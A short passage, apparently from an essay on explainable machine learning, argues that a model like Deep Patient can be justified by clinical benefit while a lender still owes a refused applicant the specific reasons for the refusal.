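Several of the positions are compatible once the meanings are separated. A hospital could be justified in using Deep Patient to decide whom to screen if a trial showed that patients benefited, even if researchers learned nothing from it about the causes of schizophrenia. But success in one sense can't substitute for success in another. An American lender can't answer a refused applicant with a study showing that its model is accurate, because the law entitles the applicant to the specific reasons for that refusal.
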